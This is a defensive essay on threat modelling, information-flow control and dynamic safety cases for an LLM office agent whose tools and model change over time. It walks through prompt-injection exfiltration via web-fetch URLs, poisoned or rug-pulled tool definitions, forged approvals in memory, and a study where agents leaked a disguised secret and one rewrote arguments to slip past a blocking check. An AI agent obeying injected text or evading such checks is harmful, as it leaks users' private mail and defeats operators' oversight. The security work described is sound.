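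In the office agent's day 0 diagram, one arrow runs from the agent to outside recipients. Information disclosure is an obvious threat there, and the confirmation box guards against it. Because the tool added on day 12 fetches web pages, the team would probably add an arrow from the web to the agent and ask whether a page could tamper with the agent's instructions. That question is worth asking, but the diagram would still lack an arrow from the mailbox through the agent to the web.

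The method fails when the team tries to draw the arrows. The developers of a conventional program decide which part passes data to which, so the team can read the arrows off the design. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's sequence of tool calls instead emerges as the model reads its context, which includes text from strangers. If the team drew every possible arrow, every tool would connect to every other tool, and the diagram would no longer show which flows deserve attention.

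Even a complete diagram can mislead a team that reviews it one element at a time. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, describes an assistant whose mail access, document search, model and tool connectors each pass a STRIDE review. An attack like EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot, could still send data out through them, because it uses each part as designed. Schneider, who sells such assessments, found that STRIDE's six categories expose the attack when the team applies them to the whole path. The categories therefore work reasonably well, but the team lacks a way to find the paths.

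### Layers, scenarios and attack trees

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) introduced MAESTRO, which divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers: the model, data operations, the agent framework, infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents and applications. Each layer has its own list of threats. Some would be easy to miss in a STRIDE review, such as a registry that lists malicious agents, a false description of what an agent can do, or tampering with monitoring data.

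After a change, a team can use the layers as a rough starting point. A new memory file, for instance, belongs under data operations. Huang also makes continuous monitoring and adaptation one of the framework's principles, but a team can't tell from that principle which earlier findings a new tool invalidates.

Schneider's own method starts from attacks. The team picks a place where an attacker can insert text and follows a concrete attack scenario through five zones: inputs, planning, tool use, memory, and messages between agents. It then turns the most serious scenarios into attack trees, which have the attacker's goal at the top and the conditions for reaching it below. Conditions are joined by AND if the attacker needs all of them and by OR if any one is enough.

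In one example, the attacker wants to steal a developer's credentials through a malicious MCP server. The attack works if

M ∧ (D ∨ R) ∧ C ∧ N,

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". M is true if the developer installs the malicious server, and C if that server can reach stored credentials. D means that the tool's definition contains hidden instructions from the start, and R that a rug pull delivers them later. N is true if the agent can send requests to the attacker's address.

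A tree like this can show a team what to redo after a change. Schneider gives only the general advice that new tools, data sources and capabilities bring new ways to attack. Suppose N is false on day 0 because the agent can't contact unknown addresses. The attack then fails regardless of the other conditions. If the agent later gets a web tool, N becomes true, and the team can re-evaluate every tree that contains N without repeating the rest of the assessment. This works only for attacks that somebody has drawn, and only if the team recorded which conditions were false on day 0 as well as which were true.

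### Catalogues of attacks

Catalogues help a team think of attack stories to draw. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists ten risks for agents, from goal hijacking to rogue agents. MITRE ATLAS collects attackers' tactics and techniques against AI systems. In November 2026 NIST published a draft taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), which arranges attacks by the stage of a system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST's announcement (2026), the draft concentrates on agents and has a new index of attacks on them. NIST is taking comments until 18 December, so the entries may still change.

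A threat catalogue doesn't describe any particular operator's system, so an operator who adds a tool still has to work out which entries now apply. Catalogues are more useful when attackers' methods change, because a new entry gives the operator a reason to reassess an agent that has not changed.

Catalogues also go out of date. In May 2026 OWASP published a table that links its ten risks to AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, and noted that the standard had no requirement for pinning tool definitions. By July the standard had an optional one. Schneider also found that a requirement on approving system changes, which OWASP's table still cites, is marked as retired in the current version of the standard.

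### The access matrix and the proof of 1976

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no program can take the current permissions of every system, and the rules for changing them, and work out whether a dangerous permission could ever reach someone or something that should not have it. Such a program would be useful for assessing agents whose permissions keep changing.

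The paper describes a system by its access matrix, a table with a row for each subject (something that acts, such as a user or a running program) and a column for each object (such as a file). Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. Subjects also count as objects, because a subject can have rights to another subject or to itself. In one of the paper's examples, Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and lets Joe run the first and read the second.

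| | Sam | Joe | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | none | none | own | own |
| Joe | none | none | execute | read |

Commands change the matrix. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then runs a fixed list of simple operations that can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects or objects. A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that didn't contain it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could leak a given right, starting from the current matrix. Owners can always give their rights away, so the analyst first removes the subjects that everyone trusts not to do so. An agent fits this description well, since "Create a sub-agent and give it read access to the mailbox" is a command that creates a subject and adds a right.

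The proof shows that such commands can imitate any computer. It uses the Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, by following a table of rules. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

Harrison and colleagues represent each cell of a Turing machine's tape as a subject. Each subject has a right to itself that represents the symbol in its cell. The subject for the cell being read also has a right to itself that represents the machine's current state. Each subject owns the next one, which records the order of the cells.

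Suppose the machine is in state q and reads X, and its rule is to write Y, switch to state p and move left. The matching command checks for the rights q and X, deletes both, adds Y in the same place, and gives p to the subject on the left. When the machine moves beyond the last cell, a command creates a new subject. At most one command applies at any time, so the matrix follows the machine exactly, and the right that stands for the final state leaks only if the machine reaches that state. A program that could answer every safety question could therefore decide whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which no program can do.

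Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the 1976 paper's other arguments, but its undecidability result stands. Under the 1976 definition, if Joe loses the right to read Data and then gets it back, that counts as a leak, because he lacked the right just before regaining it. Tripunitara and Li propose counting only rights that were absent at the start, and show that whether a right can leak remains undecidable. Their definition suits agents better, since otherwise every renewal of an expired token would count as a leak.

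### Restrictions that make the question decidable

The impossibility depends on how freely commands can change the matrix. If no command can create subjects or objects, the number of possible matrices is finite, so a program can decide the question in principle. With five subjects, ten objects and three rights, the matrix has 150 places where a right can be present or absent, which gives 2¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, possible matrices. Harrison and colleagues showed that the question without creation is PSPACE-complete, and every known general method for such problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the system.

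The question is also decidable if each command performs only one operation. That is too restrictive to be useful, because creating a file and making its creator the owner takes two operations.

Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* summarises later, more practical cases. If nothing can be deleted or destroyed, the question is decidable when each command tests for a single right, but not when commands may test for two. It is also decidable if a new subject never has more rights than its creator and different types of subject can't create each other in a cycle. Under these restrictions, a coordinating agent could create workers, but the workers couldn't create coordinators.

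The take-grant model goes further by fixing the set of commands. It represents the system as a graph, with arrows showing each subject's rights to other parties. A subject with the "take" right to another party can copy any right that party has, and a subject with the "grant" right to another party can give it any of its own rights. Subjects can also create new parties and give up rights.

If the office agent could take rights from a booking assistant, and the booking assistant could take rights from an account that reads payroll, the agent could get payroll access in two steps. Rights can spread only along suitable chains of take and grant arrows. A program can check for such a chain in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though subjects may create any number of new parties.

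### What the result means for agents that delegate

The 1976 theorem is about what the permissions allow, whatever the model chooses to do, and it rules out only a single procedure that works for every system. The 1976 paper recommended looking at restricted or individual cases. A team may still be able to prove that one particular agent can never read payroll, for example because no command in that system adds the right to do so. Shi and colleagues draw more from undecidability than it supports when they equate predicting whether an agent will take a sensitive action with the question about Turing machines, and conclude that nobody can quantify the risk in advance.

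In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove that no algorithm can predict whether an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If the agent's context and running time are limited, as they are in practice, the question becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete. They also show that agents which are safe separately can be unsafe together. In June, NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

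Operators can avoid the worst of this by choosing delegation rules that keep the question decidable. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes a system in which authority can only shrink along a chain of agents. An agent can't issue a grant for a purpose, operation or destination that its own grant doesn't include, and revoking a grant also revokes everything derived from it. To get the decidable case that Bishop describes, an operator also needs a rule against circular creation. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) examined four common systems, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and MCP's authorization model, and found no built-in confinement in three and only partial confinement in the fourth.

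Even a perfect analysis of rights would have missed the danger on day 12, because no right leaks. The agent is allowed to read mail and fetch pages. Bishop treats the movement of information separately from the movement of rights, and a rule called "pass" covers this case. If the agent (y) can read the mailbox (z) and write to a stranger's web server (x), then information can move from the mailbox to the server, although the server never gains the right to read the mailbox.

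### Day 12 and the three labels

An operator can state a rule that must hold in every configuration and refuse any change that would break it, rather than try to predict every attack path. If the rule holds at the start and every permitted change preserves it, it holds in every later configuration. *Delegation Without Trust* proposes the demanding rule that an agent must be unable to exceed the authority delegated to it, even when an attacker's text fully controls it.

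A simpler rule needs three labels for tools: reads untrusted content (U), reads private data (P), and can send data out (S). Simon Willison calls the combination of all three the "lethal trifecta", because an attacker's text can then tell the agent to find private data and send it away. If L(i) is the set of labels on tool i, the rule for a session with n tools is

L(1) ∪ L(2) ∪ … ∪ L(n) ≠ {U, P, S},

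where ∪ combines the sets. Twenty tools need only 20 sets of labels, although they form 380 ordered pairs. The check makes no assumption about what the model will do, so a new model doesn't invalidate it. Removing a tool can't break the rule either, even if it changes the model's behaviour.

| Tool | Reads untrusted content | Reads private data | Can send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Yes, in invitations | Yes | No |
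| Mailbox | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sending a message | No | No | Only after confirmation |
| Fetching a web page, from day 12 | Yes | No | Yes, in the address |

On day 0, the agent could send data out only with a user's approval, so it never had all three abilities unattended. The web tool can also send data out, even though it seems only to read, because fetching a page sends the page's address to a server, and the model writes that address. A planted email could therefore use the same trick as the mail tool's altered description on day 20 and have the agent add a subject line to the address of a page on the attacker's site. The attacker's server can record that address even if the page doesn't exist. Unless the host asks for confirmation before each fetch, mail can leave the company this way from day 12, even though the confirmation box for outgoing messages still works.

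*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested similar attacks on two agent programs with no defence in place. In one, a set of maintenance instructions told the agent to read a "checksum", which stood for a secret, from a file and put it into a DNS record. Both agents complied. Both also put a checksum-like value into the path of a web request. Four attempts involving recognisable credentials failed on both agents. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the harmless-looking value may not explain why the results differed, but it would be unwise to rely on a model to notice a secret without an obvious name.

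The operator can keep the web tool and restore the rule by removing one of the labels. The host could accept only addresses the user typed, or ask the user to confirm each one. It could also fetch pages in a separate session that receives the user's request but nothing from the mailbox.

### Objections to counting three properties

Meta's "Rule of Two" is similar to Willison's lethal trifecta. It allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three properties in a session: it handles untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change things or communicate externally. The last property is broader than Willison's, which covers only external communication. In one scenario from Zhang and colleagues, a memory file falsely states that the user has approved the permanent deletion of mail. An agent that acts on this statement does serious damage without sending anything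 out, so a check for the lethal trifecta alone could miss the attack.

An agent with only two of Meta's properties isn't necessarily safe. For example, an agent that reads public comments and can edit a public events page has no private data to lose, but a hostile comment could still make it delete every event.

It is also hard to keep a useful assistant within either rule. An assistant that reads and replies to mail already combines all three properties. The usual solution is to ask a person for approval, which brings back consent fatigue.

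The session is also a weak boundary, because memory can carry a stranger's text from one session into the next. From day 41, the office agent's memory file would permanently need the labels for untrusted content and private data, unless the host tracks where each note came from.

### Putting the labels on the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to the data instead of the tools. An agent may then have all three abilities, provided that private data doesn't reach outsiders and untrusted text doesn't choose the actions. Each value a carries a set R(a) of the people who may read it. When a program combines a and b into c, only those who may read both may read the result:

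R(c) = R(a) ∩ R(b).

If only the employee and Anna may read a message, and only the employee and the accountant may read an invoice, then only the employee may read a summary of both. Before sending anything, the host checks that the recipient may read it. A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted.

Once a private message is in a language model's context, any later output might contain part of it, so a strict system would have to treat all of that output as private.

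CaMeL, from the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* by Debenedetti and colleagues, avoids this by using two models. One receives the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a short program of tool calls. The other processes untrusted text and extracts values such as a price, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before each call. On day 35, the planted hotel page could have supplied a false price, but it couldn't have added a search for invoices.

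FIDES, a Microsoft system, labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness. It can keep untrusted results out of the planning model's context by storing them in variables, which the model can use without reading their contents.

Separating planning from reading makes an agent somewhat less useful. If an employee writes "do what Anna asks in her last email", the planning model can't choose the tools for the task until something reads the email. The separation also gives no protection if the policy is wrong or the interpreter has a flaw, so the operator has to trust both.

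### Recognising copied text

AGATE, a system by Zhang and colleagues, lets the model read everything and compares the model's output with what the model has read. As the agent reads files, web pages and tool results, AGATE stores hashes of 12-character pieces of the text, along with their source. When the model proposes a call that crosses a boundary, such as a request to an outside address, AGATE looks for the same pieces in the parts of the call that carry data. It refuses the call if the operator's policy forbids sending data from that source to that destination. On day 12, it could have caught the subject line in the web address.

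A separate check determines whether anyone authorised the action. An approval covers only the exact arguments, so changing the recipient requires a new one. By default, an approval expires after 30 minutes or three uses, whichever comes first. A claim in a document that the user has approved something doesn't count. Neither check uses a language model.

Zhang and colleagues give no overall rate of blocked attacks. In 12 scenarios with business tools, they looked for calls that matched the attack's tool and recipient. They found such calls in all 12 on OpenCode, where AGATE could only record them, and in 2 on DeepSeek Harness, where it could block them. This is weak evidence of protection, because the two programs differ and only OpenCode received an instruction containing the scenario's content. Of the two calls on DeepSeek Harness, one was a legitimate message and the other was a bypass.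 In the bypass, which occurred in the mail-deletion scenario, AGATE refused a call, the model rewrote the arguments, and a deletion request then went through.

AGATE's effect on ordinary work is clearer. It refused at least one call in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing tasks. Of the eight refusals, five blocked legitimate reuse of text, two came from mixing up files because of their names, and one correctly applied the policy. The agents may still have finished some of these tasks, but the study did not measure task completion.

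### Where flow rules fail

All of these schemes rely on labels or policies that somebody has to write. A team that mislabels the web tool as "read-only" on day 12 will still pass the three-label check. Labels can also become wrong later, when a supplier changes a tool. It is safer to give each new or changed tool all three labels until someone reviews it, because a mistake then blocks work instead of leaking data. Pinning can trigger this automatically, at least when the tool's definition changes.

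Data can also leave through a channel that the rules allow. Suppose the agent may open only 64 approved pages, and an attacker can see which ones it opens. Each page view reveals 6 bits (log₂ 64). A 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits, so nine page views are enough to reveal it, even though none of its digits appear in the addresses. Text matching can't detect this, and it also misses translations and paraphrases. AGATE is designed to decode common encodings, but the tested version didn't do so.

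An attacker could also push earlier text out of AGATE's store. The store holds 20,000 pieces of text and discards the oldest first. One document can add as many as 512 pieces, so forty long documents would displace everything the agent had read before them. The design reserves a fair share of the store for each source, which should help, but the tests don't show that this protection was running.

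Blocking one channel may move an attack to another. After Zhang and colleagues narrowed what an agent in OpenClaw could execute, the number of attacks that worked through its reading tools rose from 3 to 8. They had no matched comparison, so the restriction may not have caused the whole rise.

Operators who tire of refusals can weaken the rules, which is much the same mistake as clicking "always allow" on day 30. AGATE refused a refund that relied on a forged approval when no tools were allowed in advance, because nobody had authorised the refund tool. If the operator allows that tool in general, the authorisation check lets the call through, and the only remaining defence is the comparison of copied text.

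The code that enforces the rules can change too. AGATE depends on its own decision program, the adapter that connects it to the host, the operator's policy, the stored approvals, and the host's mechanism for intercepting calls. If the company moved the office agent from DeepSeek Harness to OpenCode in the configuration tested, it could keep the same policy and decision program, but AGATE would record forbidden calls without stopping them. It is also still unknown whether an agent could reach AGATE's own files, because Zhang and colleagues' test used a different location from the real one.

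An operator therefore has to pin the enforcement code and test it after every update to the host. To test the office agent, the operator could plant a dummy email, ask the agent to fetch a web address containing the email's subject line, and check whether the request reaches a server the company controls.

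## Assurance arguments that state when they stop holding

By day 41 the office agent has a web tool, a mail tool with a new description, standing permission to send messages, a new model and a memory file. If a manager asks whether the staff's mail is still safe with it, the security team can produce test results from day 0. An assurance argument can record which claim each result supports and under what conditions. Without such a record, the team can't tell which results still apply.

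### The parts of an argument

Engineers in safety-critical industries have written such arguments for decades, usually calling them "safety cases". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

An assurance argument has a claim at the top, which is a statement that is either true or false. The reasoning splits this claim into smaller ones and explains why they are enough to establish it. The smallest claims rest on evidence, such as a test report. The context defines the terms and where the claim applies. An assumption is something the writer takes to be true without evidence.

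Suppose the team's top claim on day 0 was that mail content doesn't reach outsiders without a user's approval. The context has to define "outsiders" to exclude the companies that host the mailbox and the model, because both receive mail in the agent's normal work. The main assumption is that users read a message before they approve it. Four smaller claims support the top one.

| Claim | Evidence on day 0 | What voids it | Automatic check |
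|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Apart from sending a message, no tool can pass data outside | A review of each tool's code and network access | A new tool, or new code or a new address for an old one | Compare tools, packages and addresses with the stored list |
| 2. The host sends a message only after a user approves that exact message | The permission settings, and a test message that the host held back | A changed setting or a new version of the host | Read the setting before each message, and repeat the test after each host update |
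| 3. Tool definitions contain nothing except directions for using the tool | A reading of every definition | Any new or edited definition | Compare hashes (pinning) |
| 4. Planted text gets the model to propose an unwanted message in fewer than 1% of attempts | 300 failed attacks through mail and invitations | A new model, memory, instruction, definition or source of outside text, or a stronger attack | Compare the configuration with the tested one, and check attack catalogues weekly |

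Claims 1 and 2 together mean that nothing leaves the company until a user clicks. If claims 3 and 4 also hold, malicious requests stay rare, so users seldom have to catch one.

None of the four checks covers the assumption about users, and changes often affect an argument through its assumptions. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, give the example of a warning buzzer on British trains. The safety argument assumes, perhaps without stating it, that drivers act on the buzzer. If it sounds more often than necessary, drivers may learn to cancel it by reflex, and the argument fails although nobody has modified the train. The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts suggests that a confirmation box can fail the same way.

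### Tracing the damage

Kelly and McDermid's method starts from a diagram of the argument that shows the evidence and context each claim rests on. When something changes, the engineer first traces the damage to the argument and then repairs it.

When a piece of evidence no longer holds, the team has to recheck the claim that rests on it and the claims above. When the context no longer holds, the team also has to recheck every claim below, because those claims inherit the context. If the team redefined "outsiders", for example, it would have to recheck all four claims, even though no tool or test had changed.

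The diagram shows only possible damage, and the engineer decides which of it is real. Kelly and McDermid recommend writing down the reason whenever the answer is "no impact". For example, the team might note that a new model doesn't affect claim 2 because the host checks approvals in ordinary code. A later reviewer can then challenge that reason.

To repair the argument, the engineer can weaken the claim, narrow the context or find new evidence. A repair can also undermine another part of the argument. If the team buys a filter that scans outgoing mail, it has added another program that reads mail, so the engineer has to recheck claim 1.

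Some arguments still hold after losing a piece of evidence. In Kelly and McDermid's example, a nuclear reactor's control system has to respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of the code gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests took 2.4 seconds. When engineers discover a flaw in the analysis tool, the tests still support the claim with time to spare, so the engineers can postpone the repair if they accept a weaker argument for a while. The office agent's argument has no such backup, because its top claim needs both claim 1 and claim 2. With a second, independent barrier, such as a rule that stops private data from flowing to outside addresses, the argument would still hold if one barrier failed.

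The diagram leaves out links between pieces of evidence. For example, if the team picked its 300 attacks by going through the list of tools, a mistake in that list also weakens the attack results.

### Reasons for doubt

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want an assurance argument to include the reasons it might be wrong, which they call defeaters. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence doesn't justify the claim, which may still be true.

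They illustrate undercutting with a program that judges whether software has passed its tests. The evidence that the judging program works is its good record on the previous version of the software. If the requirements have changed since then, that record is worth nothing for the changed requirements. To see this, they compare the probability of the evidence e if the claim c is true with its probability if c is false (¬c):

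K = (P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)).

Suppose planted text works on the office agent's model 0.1% of the time if claim 4 is true and 1% of the time if it is false. The chance that 300 independent attacks all fail is 74% if the claim is true and 5% if it is false, so K is about 0.88 and the failures strongly support the claim. After the model changes, the same 300 failures may be equally likely whether the claim about the new model is true or false. In that case K is 0, even though the test report is still accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise asking this question informally, without numbers.

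Calculating a single confidence figure for the whole argument is less helpful. If the team were 95% confident in each of its four claims, and the claims were independent, its confidence in all four would be 0.95⁴, or 81%. A more cautious rule adds the four 5% doubts, for a total of up to 20%. But Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review of 12 published methods for such calculations. In that review, every method gave implausible results after small changes to its inventors' own examples.

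A simpler approach marks each claim as supported, false or unknown. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a claim as unsupported if investigators can neither confirm nor refute a doubt about it. An unknown claim then has the same effect on the top claim as a false one, which seems right when an attacker may know the answer before the team does.

The team also has to record its doubts. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for recording a doubt, including the version of the system, the part affected, the remaining risk and the event that should reopen the question. A card for the office agent could read "unless users approve messages without reading them", and the team could reopen the question if any user approves more than 20 messages a day.

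Bloomfield and Rushby would also ask for evidence that the four claims are enough. For instance, none of the claims covers the host's crash reports, which might contain parts of a conversation and go to the host's supplier.

### The four changes

The table shows the state of each claim if nobody repairs the argument.

| Claim | Day 12, web tool | Day 20, new description | Day 30, "always allow" | Day 41, new model and memory |
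|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No other exit | False | False | False | False |
| 2. Approval of each message | Supported | Supported | False | False |
| 3. Clean definitions | Unknown | False, once somebody reads the new text | False | False |
| 4. Resistant model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

On day 12, claim 1 becomes false because the agent can put a subject line into a web address. Claim 2 remains true because the host still holds back every message. Claim 3 becomes unknown because nobody on the team has read the web tool's definition. Claim 4 also becomes unknown because none of the 300 attacks came through a web page. The top claim has therefore lost its support, and comparing the tool lists would have revealed this the same day.

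On day 20, the changed hash makes the mail tool's definition suspect. The new sentence in it, about adding subject lines to a web address, makes claim 3 false. Claim 4 needs to be rechecked because the model was tested against the attacks with the old description in its context. If the operator had repaired claim 1 on day 12 by letting the host open only addresses the user typed, the new sentence could not have caused anything to be sent out.

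The setting that the user changes on day 30 contradicts claim 2, so no investigation is needed. Claim 4 is unaffected, but only because the team worded it to cover what the model proposes. If the claim had been that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed in sending a message, its evidence would also have depended on the confirmation box, and this change would have invalidated that evidence.

The new model and memory file on day 41 give the team two more reasons to doubt claim 4. The other three claims don't depend on the model, and a local memory file can't send anything out by itself. But if the new model comes from a different supplier, the staff's mail now goes to a company that the argument's context never exempted, and the whole argument needs review.

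Reviewing every claim after every change would have taken 16 reviews. Tracing the dependencies reduces that to seven, or ten if the model's supplier changed too.

### Modules with stated guarantees

An agent with 20 tools has too many possible tool sets for anyone to write an argument for each. *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases* (Gallina, Cârlan and colleagues, 2022) addresses the same problem for convoys of road vehicles and fleets of robots, which combine their services in new ways while operating. Its approach divides the argument into connected modules and rechecks design-stage assumptions at run time.

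A module can state a guarantee G that holds as long as an assumption A does. An operator can replace the part it describes, without touching the rest of the argument, if the new part's guarantee G′ and assumption A′ satisfy

G′ ⇒ G and A ⇒ A′,

where ⇒ means "implies". The new part has to guarantee at least as much as the old one and rely on nothing more. For example, suppose the web tool's module guarantees that the tool opens only addresses the user typed, assuming that every request passes through the host. The operator could switch to another web tool with the same guarantee, but not to one that needs its own direct connection to the internet.

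This works for guarantees that ordinary code enforces, but not for claim 4. All the tools share the model's context, so the team has to test the model's behaviour in the whole configuration.

### Indicators from the running system

Traditional practice discourages frequent updates to an argument. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) summarises the traditional view as holding that an argument that needs updating once the system is in operation was invalid to begin with. This view makes little sense for an agent whose tools change every few weeks.

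A dynamic safety case, proposed by Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), connects a safety argument to measurements from the running system, so that a bad reading leads to a review of the claims involved. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) defines each safety indicator by a metric, a threshold and an exposure, which is the amount of use over which the threshold applies. For a self-steering aircraft, one indicator is at most one sideways runway overrun in a million taxi operations. If a tenth of those operations take place in a particular kind of bad weather, the indicator for that weather allows one overrun in 100,000 operations.

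Indicators are especially useful against what Denney and Pai call practical drift. Suppose an airport lets the aircraft stray further from the centre line to clear the runway faster. Nothing bad happens, so everyone concludes the new practice is safe, although the safety margin has shrunk. The office agent drifts similarly on day 30, when mail starts to go out faster and nobody notices any harm. A suitable indicator for claim 2 would be the share of outgoing messages with a matching approval, with a threshold of 100%. The first unapproved message would bring the share below that threshold, before anyone discovered a leak.

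*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in 2024, Cârlan and colleagues applied dynamic safety cases to the most capable AI models. Their system links claims to live measurements and partly automates revising the argument. They demonstrated it with a template about a model's cyber capabilities.

Lee and colleagues also offer a pattern for systems that keep changing. Its top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe" after an update. The support consists of a formal change procedure, indicators within limits, a record of approvals, and a comparison that finds no statistically significant decline from the previous version. The comparison is a poor test because a real decline rarely reaches significance in a small sample. A team that made 50 attempts on each version would nearly always pass, even if injection success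 had doubled from 1% to 2%. A better test would require confidence that any decline is smaller than a stated margin, as another of their patterns does.

*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) proposes a simpler approach for agents that employees build at work. The company records what each agent depends on and the minimum conditions for using it. It then runs checks on a schedule and after relevant changes. These checks detect operational failures, such as a source the agent can no longer reach, but the same scheduler could also run the checks for the office agent's four claims.

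### How evidence expires

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, separates two questions that a single expiry date mixes up. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ),

where Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. A test report can be genuine and in date and still not apply to the agent that is now running.

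Some evidence, such as an access review or a supplier's certificate, has an expiry date that the team can track. Often, though, a team sets a time limit because it can't see when the thing it reviewed changes. If the calendar tool ran on its supplier's machines, the team couldn't compare code hashes, so it might accept a review of the tool for 30 days and then ask for another. The 30 days would be a guess about how often the supplier changes the tool. If the supplier changed it sooner, the team would be relying on a review of code that was no longer in use.

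Other evidence stops being valid when something changes, and checking for that change directly is better than setting a time limit. The test of the confirmation box could stay valid for a year if nobody changed the host, but "always allow" made it irrelevant immediately. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat, Graydon and Bate, 2014) points out that changes to a system's operation or surroundings, as well as to its design, can invalidate evidence.

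Security evidence can also expire because attackers improve, even if the agent hasn't changed. This happened to Claude Opus 5's coding results when Gray Swan trained its automated attacker for longer. An operator relying on the earlier results could have checked the configuration every hour and found no change. In Shajari's terms, the current state Xₜ has to include what attackers can do, and someone has to keep that part current by following published attacks. Claim 4 expires this way. Claims 1 and 2 are less exposed because they don't depend on how persuasive the attacker's text is, though a newly discovered flaw in the host could still invalidate either.

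### What the agent may do in the meantime

When a claim loses its support, the operator can stop the agent, remove some of its permissions, or let it continue if someone has accepted the risk.

Taking away permissions is usually the best of these. In Shajari's design, the agent's authority depends on the claims that current evidence supports, up to a ceiling that its owner sets. The main example is a trading agent that engineers tested in calm markets. If the market becomes turbulent, the test results remain valid for calm markets but no longer apply to current conditions. The agent then has to trade smaller amounts, get a person's approval for each trade, or only make recommendations. New evidence can restore its authority.

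When an agent's permissions are narrowed, the change has to apply to work already in progress. Shajari gives each state of the agent's authority a number. An order approved under number 41 may still be waiting in a queue when new evidence lowers the trading limit and the number becomes 42. The program that submits orders then rejects the order because it carries the old number. For the office agent, the same rule would stop a message that a user had scheduled for Monday if the agent lost the permission on Sunday.

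Shajari tested this with a simulated broker. The program rejected outdated orders, and the agent's authority shrank and recovered as intended. This shows that the mechanism can work in one program, but it doesn't show that the mechanism prevents harm in real use. The mechanism also works only when information about the change reaches the program that controls the agent's authority.

On day 12, the office agent could keep its web tool if the host prompted the user to confirm each address. On day 41, with claims 1 and 2 repaired, the agent could keep running while the team retested the model, because nothing would be sent out without the user's approval. The operator might keep the memory file switched off until the tests were done. Stopping the agent makes sense if the host fails the test for claim 2, since the host also enforces every other restriction.

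The operator can also accept the risk temporarily, for example if a claim's status is unknown and the agent handles only public documents. The argument should then record who accepted the risk, why, and until when. Otherwise the exception becomes permanent, like an "always allow" permission.

*Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (2026) suggests similar steps for coding agents. Whether an agent may propose a change, edit code, merge it, release it or deploy it should depend on the current evidence and on how bad a mistake would be. But if restrictions are automatic, a supplier who edits a tool's description every day could keep an agent restricted indefinitely, and so could an attacker who learned how to trigger the checks.

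### Objections

Keeping an argument current can produce more evidence than anyone can process. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this problem with dynamic safety cases, and add that revising the argument automatically takes a lot of computation and that common standards and tools are missing. A literature review, *Safety Case Maintenance*, found that companies still update safety cases by hand, which is expensive and prone to error, and that the published methods flag more of the argument than a change affects. A small argument reduces the problem. Most checks in the office agent's table compare two stored values and need a person only when the values differ. Agents that use the same host can also share the evidence for claim 2. Retesting the model for claim 4 takes the most work, and it remains a lot of work however the argument is organised.

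People may also write an argument to justify a decision they have already made. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a system. They respond to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They say a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks, from the start of development, whereas much of the work on advanced AI tries to justify a finished system. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. Claims 1 to 3 mostly rest on decisions of that kind, but claim 4 rests on the team's failure to find a working attack.

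Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a separate team argue that the top claim is false. That team needs only one strong defeater, and for the office agent it could start with users who approve messages without reading them. It also helps to write the voiding conditions before anyone approves the agent. A check of the sending permission gives the same result on day 30 whether or not the staff like the agent, although someone who wanted a different result could still delete the check.

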